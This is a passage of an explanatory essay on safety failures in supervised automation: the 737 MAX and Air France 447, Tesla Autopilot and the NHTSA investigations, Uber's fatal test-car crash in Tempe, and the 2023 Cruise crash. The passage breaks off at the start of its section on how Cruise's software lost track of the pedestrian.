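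But two of the three crews did not, and the NTSB says that none of the three responded as Boeing had assumed. The Lion Air pilots had little chance of recognising MCAS by name, because its description was dropped from the draft crew manual while the FAA was still approving the aircraft. Nine days after that crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to describe the symptoms and instruct crews to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but too early, while the nose was still trimmed down. The trim wheel gets harder to turn by hand as speed and mis-trim increase. The electric motor was apparently on again before the crash, contrary to the FAA's instruction.

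The pilots in that cockpit also made errors, which better training might have prevented. The NTSB's report can't be used to determine how much those errors mattered, because it did not analyse the pilots' actions, as the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an announcement. Even so, it is hard to blame the crashes mainly on bad pilots when all three crews departed from the expected response and a single faulty sensor was enough to make that response necessary. Pilot error explains more of the Air France crash, where the automation had stopped flying the aircraft and nothing was counteracting the crew's inputs.

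### What changed afterwards

Airbus and Air France had known about the weakness of the pitot probes. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, they began fitting new ones on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator had studied earlier icing events and decided not to require the replacement.

The BEA issued 41 recommendations. Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports that the BEA called for better initial and recurrent training, clearer instrument messages, and a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds. Air France changed its equipment and crew training. The BEA also asked the European regulator to study a dedicated warning to help crews understand this kind of failure. The regulator's response was only "partially adequate" when the matter closed in February 2019, after Lion Air 610 had crashed. Later that year, the NTSB asked the FAA for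 systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alarms sound together.

After Lion Air 610, the FAA had tried to control the risk by giving pilots new instructions. After Ethiopian 302, regulators grounded the 737 MAX and Boeing redesigned MCAS. FAA (2022) lists the problems to fix, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands, and the amount of trim it could apply. The new version compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It also cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column, which gives them more time to work out what is wrong.

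## Tesla Autopilot and the supervising driver

Tesla's driver-assistance systems require ordinary motorists to supervise automation, a job that airlines give to trained pairs of pilots. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The Full Self-Driving (FSD) option also drives on city streets and responds to traffic signals. Despite their names, both systems require the driver to keep watching the road.

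### Why watching is harder than driving

People who are steering soon notice when they stop paying attention, because the car drifts. Under Autopilot, the car usually stays in its lane whether or not anyone is watching. Drivers may then start to monitor the system less because it has usually worked, which psychologists call automation complacency. If a system makes one dangerous error in every 1,000 trips, someone who uses it to commute twice a day will wait about two years for the first error, and every trip until then will give them reason to think they don't need to watch.

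Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance in 1993. They tested how well volunteers noticed an automated system's failures in a simulated flight task. When the volunteers also had other tasks, they noticed fewer failures if the system's reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently and the system's reliability made no difference, according to the abstract held by NASA.

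That result suggests that supervision can work if the driver does nothing else, but supervising is tiring. Volunteers who watched for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car detected fewer of them as time went on, and reported high workload and stress. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice cannot overcome it.

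Drivers who do notice a problem still need time to take over. The 8 to 10 seconds suggested for a comfortable take-over are counted from a warning, which a Level 2 system may never give. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which drivers looked at the road 41 percent of the time during automated driving and 75 percent during manual driving. After a request to take over, the share of time they spent looking at the instruments rose to 40 percent, then fell. Those drivers could expect such a request, so the figures may overstate how much Autopilot users look away. But they show that people may spend part of a take-over reading the dashboard.

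### Williston and Mountain View

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on a highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its lanes. The car struck the truck's semitrailer, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*. The driver died. This was the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot.

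Autopilot did not slow the car. According to the NTSB findings reproduced in Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, Tesla had not designed Autopilot to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and it could not do so. The automatic emergency braking did not respond either. A reconstruction showed that the two drivers could have seen each other in time to act, but neither acted.

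Banks, Plant and Stanton used the vehicle data in *Driver error or designer error* to reconstruct what the Tesla driver was doing. Autopilot had been on for about 37 minutes, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that, or about 1 percent. It displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel, six of which escalated to a sound. Each time, the driver's hands returned for one to three seconds. About two minutes before the crash, the driver set the cruising speed to 74 miles per hour.

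The two US agencies explained the crash differently. In January 2017, NHTSA found no defect and concluded that human error was the main cause. That September, the NTSB announced that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. According to Goldin's *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, the NTSB also found that Tesla's design had allowed the driver to disengage from driving for long periods and to use Autopilot in ways that contradicted the company's guidance.

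Banks and colleagues suggest that "designer error" may describe the crash better than driver error. They argue that nine months of good performance probably gave the driver a false picture of what Autopilot could do. However, the driver knew the system well enough to post videos of it online and ignored repeated warnings to hold the wheel, so the driver seems partly responsible. But designers who know that many drivers will become complacent can't treat each case as unexpected.

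The second crash happened in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. Autopilot steered a Tesla SUV out of its lane and into the gore, the wedge of road where two carriageways divide, and the car hit the barrier at its end. The NTSB attributed the crash to the system's limitations and to the driver's failure to respond, probably because of a game on a mobile phone. It also blamed Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement". An earlier collision had damaged the barrier's crash cushion. Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports the board's view that the driver would probably have survived if the state had repaired the cushion.

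Tesla judged whether drivers were engaged by measuring torque, the twisting force their hands apply to the steering wheel. Torque is easy to measure but a poor substitute for attention, because a driver can pull lightly on the wheel while looking at a phone. A driver who is watching the road may also rest both hands so evenly that the system detects no torque.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked manufacturers to restrict where such systems work and to do more to keep drivers attentive. Fortune (2019) reported that Tesla had still not responded two years later. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot had struck a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, as NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes.

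### Twelve drivers in Warwickshire

In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues studied what drivers do when nothing goes badly wrong. Twelve people each drove a Tesla Model S on public roads in England for about 40 minutes, with cameras recording them and a safety driver in the passenger seat. The researchers explained the controls and told the drivers that they remained responsible for the car, but gave no other training because Tesla's customers received none when they bought a car.

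| What happened | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual warning to hold the wheel, after 60 seconds without hands | 20 | 11 |
| Sound added, 15 seconds later | 7 | 5 |
| Driver mistaken about whether Autopilot was on | 5 | 4 |
| Drinking coffee or another secondary task | 3 | 2 |
| Driver deliberately testing Autopilot's limits | 2 | 2 |

All but one driver triggered the hands-off warning at least once. Banks and colleagues estimated that drivers had their hands off the wheel for 21.75 minutes of roughly eight hours of driving. This total consists of 20 periods of 60 seconds and seven extensions of 15 seconds, so it leaves out every period too short to trigger a warning.

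The mistakes about Autopilot's state were mode errors, like those of the airline pilots. One driver wanted to see whether the car would take a motorway exit by itself and kept both hands hovering near the wheel. A slight touch switched Autopilot off without the driver noticing, and for a few seconds nobody was steering, even though the driver was alert and ready to intervene. When the car did not take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and told the safety driver, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it".

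The study's drivers were new to the car, and the researchers had asked them to switch Autopilot on and off at certain points because the recordings came from an experiment on changing control. This switching created more chances for mode errors than an ordinary trip would. Twelve people are too few to show how common such errors are.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas crashed into emergency vehicles. By August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

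| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta, the test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or unrelated to the crash | 81 | 7 |
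| Cause unclear | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA excluded 377 of the 956 crashes from its conclusions, so news reports that call all of them Autopilot crashes overstate the finding. The investigators were mainly concerned with the crashes in the first row, and for 109 of them they could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact.

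Whether that was long enough depends on the car's speed. Suppose a car travelling at speed *v* will hit a stationary obstacle in *T* seconds if nobody brakes, and that hard braking slows it at a rate *a*. It will travel *vT* before impact but needs only *v*²/2*a* to stop, so the driver can wait no longer than

*T* − *v*/2*a*

before braking. At 74 miles per hour (33 metres per second), with braking of 7 metres per second squared, *v*/2*a* is about 2.4 seconds. The last column applies this to NHTSA's figures, although the actual speeds varied.

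| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Time left to start braking, at 74 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | At least 7.6 seconds |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 2.6 to 7.6 seconds |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | Up to 2.6 seconds |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | None |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, an attentive driver would have had at least 2.6 seconds to react, which should be enough. A driver who needed 8 seconds to take over comfortably could have stopped in at most 19 of them. Someone who first has to look up from a phone may be unable to avoid a hazard that a driver already watching the road could avoid easily.

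In 82 percent of the 135 crashes with suitable data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. We can't infer from this what share of all Autopilot users are inattentive, because the data exclude drivers who noticed the hazard and braked in time to avoid a crash. But NHTSA found that the drivers who crashed had been meeting Tesla's requirements for engagement, so its check failed in these cases. In one of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, the same error mode as in the Williston crash seven years earlier.

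The accidental switch-offs had a different cause. A driver who turned the wheel too firmly cancelled Autosteer, but cruise control kept the car moving at speed. The attention check required the driver to apply a little torque to the wheel, and slightly more torque returned the steering to the driver, who might not realise it. Of the 55 crashes after accidental switch-offs that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off.

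NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier because it combined weak driver monitoring with few limits on the system's use. In the other cars NHTSA tested, drivers could adjust the steering themselves and lane-keeping then resumed. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, which can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA objected to the name "Autopilot" as well, because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

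### The recall and the inquiries that followed

According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency began meeting with Tesla about these findings in October 2023. On 12 December Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, nearly all of which received a software update. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but this still described the problem as misuse. According to Teslarati, the update added measures for drivers who used Autosteer away from motorways or approached traffic controls, and suspended those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still use Autosteer on ordinary roads.

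NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. By January 2026, 98.8 percent of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures only installation, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether drivers pay more attention.

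It has since opened several inquiries into FSD and related features.

| Subject | Opened | Cars | Reports | Most recent known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the Autopilot recall worked | April 2024 | 2.0 million | 20 crashes | Request for information, May 2024 |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 3.2 million | 9 crashes, 1 fatal | Upgraded March 2026, further request July 2026 |
| Moving a parked car by phone | Early 2025 | 2.6 million | About 100 crashes, no injuries | Closed April 2026 |
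| Traffic violations by FSD | October 2025 | 2.9 million | At least 80 violations | Tesla's answers due February 2026 |

The visibility inquiry is the furthest advanced. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and glare, fog and dust can impair them. Tesla added software to detect this impairment and alert the driver, but NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect the impairment or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Bainbridge had asked for automation that fails obviously, but a driver using FSD may have no sign that the cameras can't pick up the car ahead.

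Tesla told NHTSA that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It has also said publicly that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the problem with glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had it. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) demanded background on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in 2021. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that the inquiry has reached the stage NHTSA must complete before it can seek a recall.

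The traffic inquiry concerns errors that look more familiar, such as driving through red lights and into oncoming lanes. NHTSA began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Carrier Management, 2025). In six of the reports, a Tesla had crashed after entering a junction against a red light. By January 2026, Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand and was asking for more time (NHTSA, 2026).

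NHTSA does not treat every new error as a serious danger. It closed its inquiry into Tesla's feature for moving parked cars remotely because the crashes were slow and caused little damage (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). It also closed an inquiry into cars that braked suddenly with nothing ahead, citing the low demonstrated hazard, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists.

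Fatal crashes have continued. In June 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told deputies that an automated driving system was on, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a fatal crash in New Jersey in which Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further federal records with key details redacted. Those records show that the automation was on, but that isn't enough to show that it caused the crashes.

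### Does supervised automation reduce crashes?

Tesla says its automation makes driving much safer. Its finance chief has reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has shown a chart with a claimed 85 percent reduction in crashes. If the automation were responsible for that difference, the harm from the crashes described above would be small compared with the benefit.

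Drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and they tend to use it on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The following invented figures describe a system that is 20 percent worse than an unaided driver on both kinds of road.

| | Crashes per million miles, motorway | Crashes per million miles, city | Share of miles on motorways | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
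| Driver alone | 1.0 | 4.0 | 30% | 3.1 |
| Supervised automation | 1.2 | 4.8 | 90% | 1.6 |

The automation appears to halve the crash rate even though it makes every road more dangerous. FSD is used more in cities, which should reduce this distortion, but drivers may still switch it off in heavy traffic or bad weather.

In a letter to NHTSA released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators list other problems with Tesla's comparison, mostly from a Reuters investigation. Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag, but compared them with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, a much broader category. NHTSA found that airbags go off in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes, so comparing airbag crashes in one group with all police-reported crashes in another would make the first group look 5.6 times safer than an equally safe second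 group. Tesla's comparison with tow-away crashes should exaggerate less, because police-reported crashes also include those after which everyone drives away.

Tesla also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer modern safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. This system brakes when the driver fails to, but like the ground proximity warning in an airliner, it leaves the person driving. It also works in a Tesla when Autopilot is off, so any crashes it prevents are not evidence for supervised automation.

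A crash counts toward Tesla's FSD figures only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. The shorter window can leave out crashes in which the automation created a danger and the driver tried to recover. A five-second limit could have missed as many as 12 of the 55 accidental switch-offs that NHTSA studied. Tesla acknowledges that it may not receive data if the car has no mobile signal or the crash damages its equipment, and such damage is most likely in severe crashes.

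Missing data can also make Tesla look worse. Most other manufacturers learn about crashes when customers file claims, while Tesla's cars report many automatically, so a higher count for Tesla might partly reflect better reporting. For this reason, NHTSA did not rely on a simple comparison of counts.

A fair test would compare the same cars on the same kinds of road, with the automation on and off. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly mileage of its cars in each driving mode, which is the missing figure needed to calculate crash rates. It did not ask for that mileage by type of road, so the rates would still not separate motorway driving from driving on other roads. Neither Tesla's percentages nor NHTSA's crash files can show whether supervising Autopilot is safer than driving without it.

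### Ways to keep the driver involved

A camera facing the driver is a better measure of attention than steering torque, because it can detect whether the driver is looking at the road. It would probably have detected the phone use suspected at Mountain View. But a driver can look at the road without thinking about it. The driver at the motorway exit in Warwickshire was watching closely and still did not know that Autopilot was off.

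How drivers respond to a warning also matters. In Warwickshire, 13 of the 20 visual warnings ended before the sound began, so drivers often put their hands back. The driver at Williston did so too, but only for a moment. Drivers monitored by a camera could similarly learn to glance up when it beeps. Suspending drivers who keep ignoring warnings gives them a stronger reason to comply, although the evidence so far does not show how well Tesla's suspensions work.

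Limiting where the automation operates does not depend on the driver's attention. Goldin reports that the NTSB argued the risk of misuse remains unless a system restricts itself to the conditions its designers intended. If Autosteer had worked only on motorways without junctions, it would have been unavailable on the highways at Williston and Warrenton, where trucks could turn across the road, but still available at Mountain View. FSD instead extends supervised driving to the streets where crossing traffic is most common.

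Training may help with mode errors, since a driver can learn what switches Autosteer off and what the display looks like afterwards. It is less promising against complacency, which practice does little to reduce. Carmakers can also remove some of the need for training by changing the controls. For example, lane-keeping can pause while the driver steers and then resume, as in the other systems NHTSA tested, so that a firm turn of the wheel doesn't leave the car with no one steering.

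## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

Tesla's customers supervise their cars with no special training, but Uber, the ride-hailing company, paid people to supervise its test cars and trained them for at least three weeks. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with an automated test car.

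Uber had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo SUV. The system was meant to work without a driver, but during tests an operator sat at the wheel and had to watch the road, much like a driver at Level 2. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on an 11-mile test route. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed that route 73 times with the automation on.

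### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. That left enough time to stop, but the software still had to work out where she was going. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how it did this:

1. It classified each object as a vehicle, a bicyclist, a pedestrian or "other", which meant unknown.
2. It gave the object a likely goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software assumed that it would stay where it was.
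3. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, to predict a path.
4. If that path crossed the car's own, it changed the car's plan.

When an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. From 5.2 seconds onward, the classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
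|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
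| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around is no longer possible |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. It then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed from 45 mph only because its route turned right at the next junction. Taking the wheel switched off the automation, so the crash did not test how an automated car behaves after hitting someone, which became the issue with Cruise in 2023.

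### Why the car did not predict a collision

To tell which way something is moving, the software needs at least two positions:

velocity = (later position − earlier position) ÷ time between them

Herzberg's earlier positions showed that she was walking steadily across the road, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her, which left it with only her latest position. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it assumed that she was travelling along the left lane like a car or a cyclist, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the SUV.

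A much simpler method, extending a straight line through two of Herzberg's positions, could have worked. She was about 10 feet from the edge of the central reservation 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, which began about 20 feet from that edge, judging by the width of the road. She had therefore covered 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or about 6 feet per second. The lane was 13.6 feet wide, so at that pace she would cross it in 2.3 seconds and enter the SUV's lane 1.6 seconds before impact. The software first placed her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds. Live sensor data are noisier than positions investigators reconstruct afterwards, but the straight line would have predicted the danger well over two seconds earlier, without the software having to identify her.

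The NTSB gives no reason for the rule about tracking history. One possible reason is that when a classification changes, the sensors may have confused two objects, and the old positions may belong to the other one.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and crossing outside a crosswalk was not among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed there and elsewhere without crosswalks, because its operators routinely encountered them and it used motorised dummies to train operators for these encounters. Beside the crash site, the central reservation had decorative brick strips that looked like a footpath, and signs telling people not to cross.

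### Safeguards that relied on each other

| Uber's choice | Reason | What had to work instead |
|---|---|---|
| No goal of crossing outside a crosswalk | Not stated | Steady recognition of pedestrians |
| One-second delay before emergency braking | False alarms | The operator |
| No hard braking just to soften a crash | Not stated | The operator |
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Its radar could interfere with Uber's, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands | Uber's software and the operator |
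| One operator instead of two | More cars on the road, and a tablet that simplified note-taking | The remaining operator's attention |
| Few checks of video from inside the car | Not stated | Operators obeying the ban on phones |

Uber called this one-second delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or applying the brakes more abruptly than a set limit. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision.

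At 43 mph (19.3 metres per second), a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in

19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres.

If a stationary obstacle is closer than that, stopping takes harder braking and the delay begins. One second later, the car has travelled 19 metres and has at most 8 left, far too little to stop in. The limit on abruptness makes the delay begin somewhat earlier, but not early enough to change the result. So once the delay had begun at this speed, the car would not brake hard for a stationary obstacle, and only the operator could make an emergency stop.

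In this crash, though, the delay probably mattered less than the failure to predict Herzberg's path. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, because the limit on how abruptly it could brake let the braking force build up only slowly. The lower speed might have improved her chances of surviving.

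The Volvo's own system would probably have done better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, this slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, also recreated the crash with a dummy and a standard car. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

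Uber had a technical reason for switching that system off, but it solved the problem after the crash. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands took priority.

According to Fortune (2019), Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one less than five months before the crash, while other companies such as Cruise used two. The second operator had used a laptop to record unusual events, so they might not have seen Herzberg either. But an operator is less likely to look at a phone for long with a colleague in the next seat.

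The cameras inside the cars could have replaced some of that supervision. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used the recordings to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Managers usually checked the recordings only after someone had reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the recordings of Vasquez.

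### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber introduced the delay because its software could falsely detect emergencies and make the car brake or swerve violently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car passes 10,000 harmless objects for every person who steps in front of it.

| Setting | Real hazards missed | False alarms per 10,000 harmless objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1% | 100 |
| Strict | 10% | 10 |

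The strict setting removes 90 percent of the false alarms but misses ten times as many real hazards. Real hazards are so rare that most alarms are false under either setting. A car that brakes hard for 100 false alarms may well cause a crash, since the driver behind has no reason to expect it. Before the Tempe crash, other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times while the automation was on, although the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of those crashes.

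Waiting is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, because many of them disappear after more sensor readings. It does little harm when a possible collision is five seconds away, but Uber's software waited only once the situation already called for hard braking, when a second was most valuable. It could instead have slowed gently four seconds before a possible collision with an object it could not identify, which would have caused little delay if the object had turned out to be harmless. A car that did this too readily would be slow and annoying to follow, but it would rarely need to brake violently.

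The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to Uber combining the delay with a rule against braking solely to reduce the force of a crash, while also removing other safeguards. Uber later phased out the delay and reported no increase in false emergency braking. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45 and had changed other parts of the software, so the later result does not prove that the delay was unnecessary in 2018.

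Uber also changed the software to keep an object's tracking history and to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. In a simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her personal phone had distracted her. She had looked down toward the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it.

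Investigators who visited the road at night found that the streetlights would have let an operator see Herzberg, although video from the car made the road look very dark. They estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start braking. If anything, this estimate is low, because the NTSB seems to have subtracted the car's full stopping time. The formula applied to the Tesla crashes gives almost a second more.

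The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing operators poorly and failing to deal with automation complacency, and traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited as contributing factors Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which she may have made because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

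Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the company had been complacent too, because it dropped the second operator when the tests were going well. In the same statement, he repeated the familiar claim that more than 90 percent of crashes are typically related to driver error.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green agrees with the NTSB's account of how repeated uneventful laps erode attention, but finds it inexplicable that the board then named the operator as the probable cause. The distinction matters because readers remember a probable cause better than a list of contributing factors. But Green goes too far in calling the loss of vigilance "inevitable". Investigators obtained records showing that Vasquez's account had been streaming a television show since 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road. Monotony on that trip can't explain a show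 that was already playing when the trip began, although dozens of earlier safe laps may have led her to believe that watching one was harmless.

### Who took the blame

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. In September 2020 they charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone while a show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. If her lawyers were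 right, Uber's own messages may have distracted her from watching the road.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) described this pattern before prosecutors charged Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure. This "protects the integrity of the technological system" at the expense of the nearest operator, who may have had little control over what the system did. Her earlier examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where she says news coverage focused more on operators and pilots than on design. After the Tempe crash, too, attention soon moved from Uber to Vasquez. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the operator.

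Elish does not claim that this always happens. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer. She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

Her argument explains why Uber's decisions got less attention than they deserved, but it is less convincing as a defence of Vasquez. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez had a clear view, working brakes and training for this very hazard, and she knew that Uber banned phones. She had accepted a job on which other people's lives depended, and the prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only." The Arizona State Law Journal raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly, but Vasquez had seconds,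 which is enough for an attentive driver.

Holding her responsible does not make Uber less responsible. Punishing an operator may deter others from watching television at the wheel, but Uber's design depended on every operator paying attention on every trip. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if operators had watched the road properly on 99 percent of those trips, they would have failed to on about 500.

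## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran taxis in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. Unlike Uber's test car, which depended on an operator who might look away, these taxis had to respond to a crash automatically. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran over her. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

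Most of what is publicly known comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and then filed with a California regulator. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told officials. Cruise blacked out parts of Exponent's report to protect business information. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two reports' timelines and drew safety lessons, which was not the purpose of either report.

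### Seventeen seconds at Fifth and Market

The empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
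|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crosswalk. The Cruise car is travelling at about 5.5 mph and accelerating. |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane. Its speed is about 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking and carries her on its hood and roof. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph. |
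| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again. |
| 5.8 | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest. |

The Nissan's driver fled. The police concluded that this driver was "most at fault", and also cited the pedestrian.

### How the software lost her

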